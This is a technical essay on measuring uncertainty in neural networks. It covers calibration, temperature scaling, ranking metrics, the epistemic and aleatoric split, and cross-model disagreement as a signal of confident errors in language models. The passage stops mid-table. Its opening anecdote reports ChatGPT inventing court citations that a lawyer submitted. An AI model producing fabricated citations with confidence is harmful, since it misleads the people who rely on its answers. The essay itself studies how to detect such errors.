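# Epistemic uncertainty and confidence scores as guides to error in overconfident neural networks

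## The claim, and what confidence and overconfidence mean

A confident error is a wrong answer that a neural network gives with high confidence, or gives every time someone asks the same question. For example, a New York lawyer who used ChatGPT for legal research submitted citations to court cases that the model had made up. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) mentions this incident as a reason to want better uncertainty estimates from language models, which are neural networks that write text. A made-up citation has a case name, a court and a year, just as a real one does, so its wording doesn't warn the reader. A separate uncertainty score might, if it were higher for answers that are more likely to be wrong.

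Most of the numbers people use to warn of error come from the same model that produced the answer. A line of research holds that a better warning can come from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the model is the right one for the input. MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, a press release about new work, brought the idea to a general audience in March 2026. According to MIT News, research has shown that epistemic uncertainty "can be a better way to assess true uncertainty when a model is overconfident". Kimia Hamidieh, the MIT graduate student who led that work, explained that ChatGPT may give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong, but if Claude or Gemini answers the same question differently, the difference gives a sense of the epistemic uncertainty.

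MIT News doesn't cite a study for its phrase "research has shown". The underlying paper, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026), cites several strands of earlier work. The oldest concerns ensembles, which are sets of models that receive the same input. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) got many slightly different networks out of one by switching off random units, while Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained several networks separately. The division of uncertainty into kinds comes from Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), and the idea of measuring epistemic uncertainty as a model's divergence from other plausible models comes from Schweighofer and colleagues (2023).

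The rest of the list is about language models. Hamidieh and colleagues cite Kossen and colleagues (2024) on how scores from repeated sampling can fail, and Simhi and colleagues (2025) for evidence that models produce falsehoods with high certainty. Xue and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement with a second model adds information where repeated sampling of the first has reached its limits. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024) estimated epistemic uncertainty by prompting one model repeatedly with its own earlier answers, but Hamidieh and colleagues say the gains came mainly on questions with several valid answers.

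The phrase "research has shown" covers several kinds of work. Some of these works show that one model's confidence fails, some propose a way to measure disagreement between models, and fewer compare confidence with disagreement on wrong answers. The MIT experiments are probably the most direct support for the sentence. The sentence is also modest ("can be") and rather vague, since a score can be a "better way to assess true uncertainty" in at least two senses that differ in practice.

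### Where a confidence score comes from

An image classifier ends in a layer that produces one score per class. These scores are its logits, and each can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_K}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to one. For example, suppose a classifier has the classes cat, dog and fox, and its logits for a picture are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and their sum is about 11.11. The probabilities are therefore about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts "cat".

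The usual confidence score is the highest of these probabilities, here 0.67, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) established as the baseline for detecting errors. Entropy, $H=-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, uses all the probabilities instead. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally probable, so high entropy means low confidence. The two scores can rank outputs differently. For example, (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same highest probability, but their entropies, using natural logarithms, are 0.67 and 0.95.

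A language model runs the same softmax over its whole vocabulary each time it picks the next token (a word or a piece of one), so a twenty-token answer has twenty probabilities. Tao and colleagues combine them with a geometric mean, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0.74. This measures how likely that particular wording was, which is slightly odd because a model may spread its probability over several wordings of one correct answer.

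Other confidence scores don't use token probabilities. A user can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer, or a second model can judge how much the answer hedges with words like "probably" and "might". Tao and colleagues compared token probabilities, stated percentages and hedging across 80 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and hedging performed best. Some of that lead is suspect for the smallest models because they often failed to follow the instructions. The judging model marked such answers as uncertain, and many of them were wrong anyway.

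The score that matters most for the MIT claim is self-consistency: ask the same model the same question $n$ times and see how far the answers $r_1,\dots,r_n$ agree. Hamidieh and colleagues turn this into an uncertainty score,

$$1-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(r_k,r_j),$$

where $s$ measures how similar two answers are in meaning. Ten answers that all mean the same thing give a value near zero. Ten repetitions of the same mistake also give a value near zero.

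### Overconfidence

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of correct answers. The example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* is a batch of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right. In symbols, with $\hat Y$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat P$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

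$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the rate at which it is right. Overconfidence is a property of a set of predictions, so one wrong answer at 95% confidence doesn't show that the model is overconfident. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets, on average, five in every hundred of its 95% answers wrong, so correcting overconfidence doesn't eliminate confident errors.

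Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53% for a 110-layer ResNet, a standard type of image network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. They attributed the miscalibration to training, though they did not claim to have proved the cause. Once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. In one of their runs, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

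Results for language models are less consistent. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites work by Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) in which models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning then make their calibration worse. Reinforcement learning may do so because it rewards a correct answer equally whether the model worked it out or guessed. Isha Puri, an MIT doctoral student quoted on this in the trade-press article *With an excess of confidence, Large Language Models (LLMs) can lie*, describes models as becoming "more capable and more overconfident at the same time". Yet Tao and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models were better calibrated after post-training, and better still in their reasoning mode. It isn't obvious how to reconcile these results, though the choice of confidence score may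 account for some of the difference.

### Calibration and ranking

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 95% confidence and seven are right. Relabeling all ten as 70% would make calibration on this batch perfect, but it wouldn't show which three are wrong, because all ten would still have the same score. Identifying those three requires a score that ranks well, meaning that it gives wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones, whatever its absolute values.

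A score can also rank errors well when it is badly calibrated. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) imagine two models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay where it is. Model A is right 95% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.95 on every prediction. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help identify mistakes because it is always the same. Model B has an ECE of 40%, yet an investor who acts only on its 0.6 predictions never acts on a wrong one. Real models are less extreme, but Tao and colleagues also found among their 80 language models that good calibration does not necessarily come with good error ranking.

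The best-known repair for overconfidence shows how far the two can separate. Guo and colleagues popularised temperature scaling in 2017, and it is still the most popular method of its kind: Mattei and Loureiro note that the Scikit-learn software library now includes it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends it as the simplest and most effective correction after training. It divides every logit by a single number $T$, the temperature:

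$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T}+\dots+e^{z_K/T}}$$

Developers choose the $T$ that makes the probabilities best fit labelled examples held out of training. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With $T=2$, the cat, dog and fox probabilities go from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, adjusting the temperature alone cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

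Dividing the logits by a positive temperature $T$ doesn't change which one is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. With two classes, it doesn't change the order of inputs by confidence either. Confidence in that case is $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$, where $d$ is the larger logit minus the smaller, so an input with a larger $d$ has higher confidence at every temperature. If a two-class model is more confident in some wrong answer than in some right one, changing the temperature can't reverse that order.

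With three or more classes the order can shift, because confidence then depends on all the other classes as well. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a toy case with four classes and three images:

| Image | Class probabilities at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=0.3$ | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.594 | 0.450 | 0.328 |
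| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.771 | 0.400 | 0.296 |
| C | 0.30, 0.38, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.575 | 0.380 | 0.299 |

Image A has the highest confidence at $T=1$, but its top two logits are close. At low temperatures, confidence depends almost entirely on the gap between the top two logits, so B overtakes A. At high temperatures, confidence depends mainly on the gap between the top logit and the average of all the logits, and C's confidence is slightly higher than B's. This is easy to miss because people use "ranking" for two different things. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* credits temperature scaling with preserving the ranking of predictions, meaning the order of the classes for one input. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) had already distinguished this from the order across inputs, which is the one that matters for finding errors.

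Studies differ on how much temperature scaling helps confidence rank errors. Galil and colleagues examined 523 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that temperature scaling mostly improved error ranking as well as calibration, sometimes by a lot. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested it on three networks on CIFAR-100. Calibration clearly improved, but confidence remained about as poor a guide to which answers to reject as it had been before. The two studies used different datasets and measures, so both findings may be right for the cases they tested.

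Rabanser and Papernot also argue more generally that if recalibration keeps scores in the same order, a user who rejects the least confident fifth of answers will reject exactly the same answers as before. A substantial improvement has to reorder the answers, which requires richer information about each input. They list disagreement among several models as one source of this information, and a small additional network that learns to predict the model's mistakes from its internal features as another. The limits of recalibration are therefore a reason to consider epistemic uncertainty as a guide to error, but they don't show that it is the best guide available.

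### Two measures of ranking

Tests of the claim mostly report two numbers, AUROC and AURC. In a hypothetical example, a model gives six answers, four right and two wrong, and we sort them from least to most uncertain.

| Answer | Uncertainty score | Outcome | Error rate among this answer and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | right | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | right | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | wrong | 1/3 |
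| 4 | 0.30 | right | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0.40 | right | 1/5 |
| 6 | 0.60 | wrong | 1/3 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, with ties counting half. The two wrong and four right answers in the table make eight pairs. Answer 6, which is wrong, scores above all four right answers, and answer 3, the other wrong one, scores above two of them, so six of the eight pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The ten answers that all carried 70% also get 0.5, since every pair is a tie. Halving all six scores in the table could improve or worsen calibration, but the AUROC would stay at 0.75.

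AURC (the area under the risk-coverage curve) measures the average error rate among accepted answers as a user rejects fewer uncertain ones. The user accepts only the most certain answer, then the two most certain, and so on up to all six. The last column gives the error rate at each step, and the average of those six rates, about 0.19, is the AURC. Lower is better. Ranking both wrong answers last would reduce it to about 0.09, the lowest possible value for these answers. It can't reach zero because at full coverage the user accepts both wrong answers whatever their scores.

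This dependence on accuracy makes AURC unreliable for comparing different models. In the stock-market example, A has an AUROC of 0.5 and B a perfect 1, yet A's AURC is 0.05 and B's is about 0.23, so AURC ranks A as better even though A's uncertainty scores don't separate its mistakes from its correct answers. AURC is fairer for comparing two uncertainty scores on the same set of answers. AUROC also has a weakness that matters for the MIT claim. It averages over all pairs, so a new score can raise it by ranking the low-confidence answers better and still miss answer 3, the confident error. A test of the claim has to look at the confident answers separately, as Hamidieh and colleagues do in part of their work.

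### What the claim assumes

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and remains even with the right model. For example, the next roll of a fair die stays uncertain however long one studies the die. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right for an input, and more data or knowledge could reduce it. A traveller who doesn't know whether the last bus leaves at eleven or at midnight can resolve that uncertainty by checking the timetable. The Kempner Institute's *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* describes epistemic uncertainty as "in the eyes of the beholder" and predicts that it will shrink as language models train on more data.

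MIT News and Hamidieh et al. use "aleatoric" more loosely, for how much one model's answers vary. A model that alternates between two dates for a battle has high aleatoric uncertainty in this loose sense but not in the strict one, because the date is a settled fact that a better model would get right.

Epistemic uncertainty is a better guide to error than confidence only if three conditions hold. First, a single model's confidence must miss some of the uncertainty left by its training. If a network's highest probability always fell on inputs that its training hadn't prepared it for, there would be little need for a second score. Second, people must be able to use a handful of models to estimate the disagreement among all the models that would fit the data. Third, models must tend to disagree where the answer is wrong and agree where it is right. Models can also agree on a wrong answer, as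 when five language models have learned the same false date from the same websites.

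## What it means to be uncertain about the model

Statisticians encountered this kind of overconfidence decades before language models became common. Applied statisticians often try several models on a dataset, keep the one that fits best, and compute error bars as if that model were known to be right. The error bars account for uncertainty about the model's coefficients, but not for the chance that the analyst picked the wrong model. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, described a model as a structure plus parameters. For example, if the structure is a straight line relating the outcome to temperature, the slope is a parameter. Few statistical methods accounted for uncertainty about the structure, though most did so for the parameters.

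One of his examples is a forecast of the oil price. In 1980 a working group of 43 economists and energy experts ran ten econometric models under twelve scenarios for supply, demand and growth. In the scenario the group treated as the plausible middle case, the ten forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, and the spread between them implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price in 1986 was about $13. All ten models used the same assumptions about the future, so the spread between them couldn't reflect the risk that those assumptions were wrong.

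Draper redid the calculation using only information from 1980. He gave some weight to all twelve scenarios, kept the differences between models, and added a forecast error for each model, though he had to assume the size of these errors. The 90% range became $20 to $92. About 40% of the total variance came from differences between scenarios, another 40% from differences between models, and 20% from the models' own forecast errors. The wider range would have made a crash look possible but still very unlikely, with only a 1% chance of a price below $14.

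In *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference*, Chatfield (1995) thought uncertainty about the model was probably more serious than other kinds of uncertainty that statisticians had studied much more. Analysts increasingly chose, fitted and checked a model on the same data, which can bias the estimates and make the error bars too narrow. The effect can be severe. Draper describes a simulation in which Adams (1991) applied 114 model-building strategies to data whose predictors had no relation to the outcome. The average p-value should have been 0.5, but the most opportunistic strategy produced average p-values well below 0.001, which an analyst would normally read as overwhelming evidence of a relationship.

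The Bayesian remedy is to keep several structures $S_1,\dots,S_m$ and average their predictions of $y$, with more weight on the structures that the data $x$ make more probable:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} p(S_i\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,S_i)$$

*Bayesian model averaging* (Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, 1999) is a tutorial on this method, which improved predictions on new data in the paper's examples. A commentator whose response was published with the tutorial was less impressed. In an example about liver disease, 81% of the patients whom model averaging had placed in the high-risk group died, against 75% and 72% for two methods that select a single model. The standard errors were 5 or 6 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The commentator expected repeated tests to confirm only a small advantage.

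### Who decides what is reducible

Uncertainty about a model's structure is epistemic, since more data or knowledge could help an analyst choose a structure. But the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a paper on risk in engineering, calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' word for aleatoric) if the modeller doesn't foresee one. On this view, an uncertainty can change category when a better instrument becomes available.

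Suppose a digit classifier receives an image so blurred that it could be a 3 or an 8. The uncertainty is aleatoric for a developer who has to work with that image, because no amount of extra training would resolve it, but epistemic for someone who can take a sharper picture.

Any estimate of aleatory uncertainty has epistemic uncertainty of its own. Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, gives the example of wind on a building. The wind is random, but engineers use historical data to estimate how it varies, and more data would improve the estimate. Neural networks have the same problem, because a network's estimate of how ambiguous an input is comes from the same imperfect training as its answer.

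Aleatoric uncertainty has no meaning for some inputs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch et al., 2021) restricts the term to inputs like those in the training data. Aleatoric uncertainty concerns how often each label would occur for a given input, and there is no fact about how often a picture of a shoe is a 3 rather than an 8. A digit classifier still outputs ten probabilities for the shoe. Their entropy can be anywhere from low to high, and it can differ even between networks trained on the same data.

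### Weights, kinds of model and the ideal model

"Uncertainty about the model" can mean uncertainty about the weights of one architecture, uncertainty about which kind of model to use, or the distance between the model in hand and an ideal one. Draper's analysis of the Challenger disaster helps separate these meanings. The space shuttle exploded in January 1986 after a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, and the night before the launch, engineers had worried that cold might make the O-rings fail. The available data covered six joints on each of 23 earlier flights, all launched at 53°F or above, so any estimate of the risk at the forecast temperature of 31°F was an extrapolation.

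Draper fitted six model structures to the data and used each to calculate the probability that a given joint's main O-ring would erode at 31°F. Logit, probit and complementary log-log are three S-shaped curves for turning a temperature into a probability.

| Structure | Mean estimate of the erosion probability | Variance of the estimate | Probability of the structure given the data |
|---|---|---|---|
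| Complementary log-log, temperature | 0.97 | 0.009 | 0.28 |
| Logit, temperature | 0.90 | 0.023 | 0.29 |
| Probit, temperature | 0.85 | 0.033 | 0.30 |
| Logit, temperature and test pressure | 0.88 | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Logit, temperature and its square | 0.54 | 0.204 | 0.06 |
| No temperature effect | 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |

The variance column gives the uncertainty about the coefficients within one structure, which corresponds to uncertainty about a network's weights. The differences between the rows reflect uncertainty about the kind of model. The five structures that include temperature fit the earlier flights about equally well, and their curves nearly coincide over that range, so an engineer couldn't tell from the fit which one to trust at 31°F. Draper's weighted average of all six had a variance of 0.047, more than twice that of the simple logit model. About 30% of the weighted average's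 variance came from differences between structures.

The structure with no temperature effect has by far the smallest variance, but its probability given the data is only half a percent. Some people involved in the launch decision favoured the view that temperature had no effect. An analyst who had used only this structure would have reported a 5% risk with very narrow error bars. A model can therefore be badly wrong even when there is little uncertainty about its weights.

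Distance from the ideal model is the gap between any of these estimates and the true risk at 31°F. The table can't show this gap, and all six structures could be wrong in the same direction. Draper concedes that averaging can't protect against possibilities that none of the models cover. An analyst could set aside some probability for "other", but nobody knows how much or where to put it.

More data doesn't always close this gap. If an analyst fits a straight line to a curved relationship, enough data will make the slope almost certain, but the line will still be wrong. Statisticians call this misspecification. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, mention it only in a footnote, saying that it is important but difficult to tackle formally and that analyses often omit it.

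An ensemble of models trained the same way from different random starting weights mostly reflects uncertainty about the weights. A comparison of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also reflects differences in training data and methods. Hamidieh and colleagues start from the distance to an ideal model, whose answers would follow the true distribution of answers. Because nobody has such a model, they follow Schweighofer and colleagues in replacing it with a set of real models, assuming that the average of the set's answers follows the true distribution.

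If all the models share an error, their average contains it too, so the measured epistemic uncertainty is close to zero even though the distance from the ideal is large. Hamidieh and colleagues use models from different vendors partly to avoid this, and they warn against using near-copies of one model, which would agree even if the model were misspecified. But they expect their models to have trained on overlapping or similar data, which probably makes shared errors more common.

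### Splitting an ensemble's entropy

The most widely used formula for epistemic uncertainty needs only the members' probabilities. Suppose $M$ networks receive the same input, and network $m$ gives class $y$ the probability $p_m(y)$. Their averaged prediction is $\bar p(y)=\frac1M\sum_m p_m(y)$, and its entropy is the total uncertainty:

$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_y \bar p(y)\log_2\bar p(y)=-\frac1M\sum_{m}\sum_y p_m(y)\log_2\bar p(y)$$

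The second step only writes out the average in front of the logarithm. Since $\log_2\bar p=\log_2 p_m-\log_2(p_m/\bar p)$, the expression splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}\sum_y p_m(y)\log_2\frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)}}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The average member entropy is the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty, on the reasoning that if someone found out which member was right, only that member's entropy would remain. Mutual information is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. It is the average distance of the members' predicted probabilities from the ensemble's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. Draper splits variance in the same way, into an average variance within structures and a variance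 between them.

Here are three cases with five networks and two classes, A and B. Logarithms are base 2, so the results are in bits and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1.

| Probabilities for class A | Average | Total uncertainty | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five give 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Four give 0.99, one gives 0.01 | 0.794 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
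| All five give 0.99, but the answer is B | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When four networks are confident in A and one is confident in B, each network's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, too low to signal a possible error. Nearly all of the total uncertainty comes from the disagreement between networks. The MIT claim relies on this kind of case. But mutual information describes the ensemble as a whole, and it would be 0.65 bits whether the four were right or the one was. Its individual terms show more clearly which network is the outlier. Each of the four is 0.27 bits from the average prediction, while the fifth is 2.18 bits from it.

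When all five networks give 0.99 to the wrong class, both parts of the split are small. No formula that uses only these probabilities could distinguish this shared error from five correct answers at 0.99.

The ensemble whose members all give 0.5 also has zero mutual information, although its prediction will be wrong about half the time if those probabilities are accurate. Ranking inputs by mutual information alone would put this case level with one where all the members confidently agree. Epistemic uncertainty alone is therefore a poor guide to errors caused by ambiguous inputs. Any advantage it has should appear among answers where each network is confident, and a score that has to cover both kinds of error needs to use total uncertainty.

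Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate the intended behaviour with an ensemble of five networks on a simple problem with one input variable. Mutual information was high only for inputs outside the training data. The entropy of the averaged prediction was high both for those inputs and where the classes overlapped, so it couldn't be used to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones.

### Grouping loss

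Mutual information compares models with one another. Researchers can also compare a model's confidence with how often it is right on each type of question, which can expose errors that an overall calibration test misses. Suppose a language model answers 100 questions at confidence 0.8 and gets 80 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on this batch. Half of the questions concern famous events, where the model is always right, and half concern obscure ones, where each answer has a 60% chance of being right. A confidence of 0.8 is too low for the famous events and too high for the obscure ones, but the two errors cancel in the average.

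The cost of this mixing is the grouping loss. Let $c$ be the confidence, let $q$ be the true chance that an answer is right, and let $R$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Among the answers that share a confidence $c$, the average squared error splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(c-R)^2]=\underbrace{(c-\mathbb{E}[q])^2}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(q)}_{\text{grouping}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{noise}}$$

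In the example, the calibration part is 0 because the average of $q$ is 0.8. The grouping part is 0.04 because each true chance is 0.2 away from 0.8. The noise is 0.12, which brings the total to 0.16, and it would remain even if the model reported 1 for the famous events and 0.6 for the obscure ones. A better model could remove the 0.04, so grouping loss counts as epistemic uncertainty, in the sense of distance from the ideal. Replacing 0.8 with another number for the whole batch can't remove the grouping loss.

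An ensemble can also miss this error. If five networks all gave each of these answers a confidence of 0.8, their mutual information would be zero, although each confidence would be 0.2 away from the true chance.

Grouping loss matters most when people act on confidence. Suppose a wrong answer costs a user $10, and checking with a stronger model, assumed to be always right, costs $3. At a confidence of 0.8, the expected cost of accepting an answer is $2, so the user accepts every answer at that confidence. But for answers about obscure events, the true expected cost is $4, so checking one would save $1 on average. That $1 is the excess decision risk, the extra cost of deciding with the model's probability instead of the true one.

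*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (2026) introduces estimators for grouping loss and excess decision risk. The estimators found substantial grouping loss in language models answering questions with built-in aleatoric noise, though less in larger models and in models with instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). They also find groups of questions on which a model is systematically over- or underconfident. A system that used the estimators to pass risky answers to a stronger model achieved higher accuracy at a lower cost than competing approaches. These results support the view that confidence leaves out usable information about error, but they don't show that disagreement between models would recover the same information.

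### Objections to mutual information

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of the entropy split but question what its parts mean. They list properties that a reasonable measure should have and check whether the standard measures have them. One is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when nothing is known about the right probability. For two classes, researchers often represent this ignorance by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Total uncertainty is then 1 bit, but mutual information, the epistemic part, is only 0.28 bits, and the aleatoric part is 0.72.

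Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the weight is on a probability of 0 and half on a probability of 1. Someone with these beliefs already knows that the outcome is certain and only has to learn which outcome it is. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

They also want epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when all the predictions shift by an equal amount. Mutual information can change, from 0.03 bits for two networks that give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.11 bits for two that give 0.8 and 1.0. This isn't obviously a defect, because in the second pair one network gives zero probability to an outcome that the other gives a probability of 0.2.

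Wimmer and colleagues also claim, apparently mistakenly, that mutual information can violate the requirement that epistemic uncertainty shouldn't fall when predictions spread out around the same average. Such a spread leaves total uncertainty unchanged, because the total depends only on the average, and it lowers the average member entropy, because entropy is concave. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it must rise. For example, moving two networks' predictions from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.8 raises it from 0.03 to 0.28 bits. Their example changes the average from 0.7 to 0.5, so it doesn't test the requirement.

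Wimmer and colleagues also object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Before a model has seen any data, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale with the same maximum, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even if the outcome is a coin toss. At least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. The average member entropy isn't even a reliable bound, since it comes from networks that may be wrong about how noisy the data are.

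They tested this on image classifiers, including ensembles of ten networks with different random starting weights. As they increased the training data from 1% to 100% of the available images, the aleatoric estimate fell in three of four cases. True aleatoric uncertainty can't fall this way, because more training data doesn't make the images less ambiguous. In another test, they shrank pictures to 3×3 pixels. Accuracy collapsed and the aleatoric estimate rose. They had expected the epistemic estimate to rise somewhat too, but it mostly stayed very low.

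The division of uncertainty also depended on how the different predictions were generated. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. With a Laplace approximation, which draws variations around the weights of one trained network, almost all of the increase in uncertainty was epistemic. With an ensemble of separately trained networks, both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty rose. Total uncertainty behaved fairly sensibly in these experiments, so the main difficulty is dividing it into these two parts. Later measurements of how closely the two parts track each other in larger image classifiers suggest a similar difficulty.

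One of several proposed improvements is to represent ignorance with something other than a single probability distribution over models. A credal set, for example, is a set of probability distributions with no claim about which is more likely. It can distinguish a probability that could be anywhere between 0 and 1 from one that is exactly 0.5. Hüllermeier and colleagues (2022) proposed a decomposition for credal sets in which the epistemic part can be up to twice as large as the aleatoric part. According to Wimmer and colleagues, however, such representations don't necessarily make it simpler to split uncertainty.

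Another option is to measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately instead of subtracting one from the other. Mukhoti and colleagues require epistemic uncertainty to be high for an input unlike anything in the training data and to fall once that input is added to the training data. They estimate it from the density of training examples near the input in the network's internal features, with higher density meaning lower uncertainty. For aleatoric uncertainty, they use the entropy of the network's output. When they trained on more of a digit dataset that included ambiguous digits, the density rose and the entropy stayed roughly the same, as their definitions require. However, the density estimate measures how unfamiliar an input is, and a model can also be wrong about familiar inputs.

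These objections apply more to the name "epistemic uncertainty" than to the MIT claim. A measure of disagreement between models can still rank errors well even if it measures ignorance poorly. But the objections do mean that low mutual information is not evidence that the models have learned enough about an input to answer correctly.

### Whether self-consistency measures aleatoric uncertainty

Self-consistency is arguably a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, and Hamidieh and colleagues and much of the work on language models call it that. In the entropy split, the aleatoric part is the uncertainty that remains once the model is fixed. Repeated sampling from one language model is similar, since it holds the model fixed and measures how much the answers vary in meaning.

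The term "epistemic uncertainty" is misleading when people take it to describe the question. A model's uncertainty between two dates for a battle is epistemic by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's criterion, because a modeller could reduce it by letting the model look up the date. A request to name a French painter has many good answers, and a better model might vary its answers just as much. Sampling alone can't distinguish these cases, because the answers vary in both.

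Self-consistency also depends on settings unrelated to the question. Developers can lower the sampling temperature until the model gives practically the same answer every time. The measured "aleatoric" uncertainty then drops to nearly zero, even though the question is as ambiguous as before and the model has learned nothing new.

The label "aleatoric" affects how people read the MIT results. When Hamidieh and colleagues describe confident errors as having low aleatoric uncertainty, they mean that the model keeps giving the same answer, which doesn't imply that the question is clear or free of noise. Their total score is the average difference in meaning between one model's answers and those of the other models, and they obtain the epistemic part by subtracting the model's disagreement with itself. "Disagreement within a model" and "extra disagreement between models" would probably be more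 accurate names for the two parts, and using them wouldn't change how the total score ranks answers.

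## Why one network's confidence can miss its own ignorance

Training adjusts a network's weights until it classifies the training examples well, and it ends with one set of weights. Many other sets would have fitted those examples about as well. When the network receives a new input $x$, its softmax layer computes $p(y\mid x,w)$, the probability of class $y$ on the assumption that the weights $w$ are right. Someone who also wants to account for doubt about the weights has to average over all the sets that the training data $D$ leave plausible:

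$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

This averages over a network's weights in the way statisticians average over model structures. A single network supplies only one term of the average. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) wrote in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, their paper on randomly switching off units, that people often misread the softmax output as the model's confidence. In their sketch of a two-class problem, the single fitted curve gave one class a probability of 1 at a test point far from the training data, while the whole range of plausible curves gave a much less certain answer.

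Averaging doesn't necessarily improve the prediction itself. Gal and Ghahramani also trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii and tested how they extrapolated. Far from the data, an ordinary network predicted an implausible value with no indication of uncertainty. The averaged predictions were also implausible, but they had wide error bands.

### A network with one input

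Suppose a network sorts cherries from plums by their diameter $x$ in centimetres, and all the fruit in its training data measure between 2 and 6 cm. It has two hidden units of the most common kind, rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x-2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x-6)$$

The logit for "cherry" is always 2, and the logit for "plum" is $h_1-\tfrac12 h_2$. A second network is the same except that its logit for "plum" is $h_1-2h_2$.

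| Diameter | Probability of plum, network 1 | Probability of plum, network 2 | Average |
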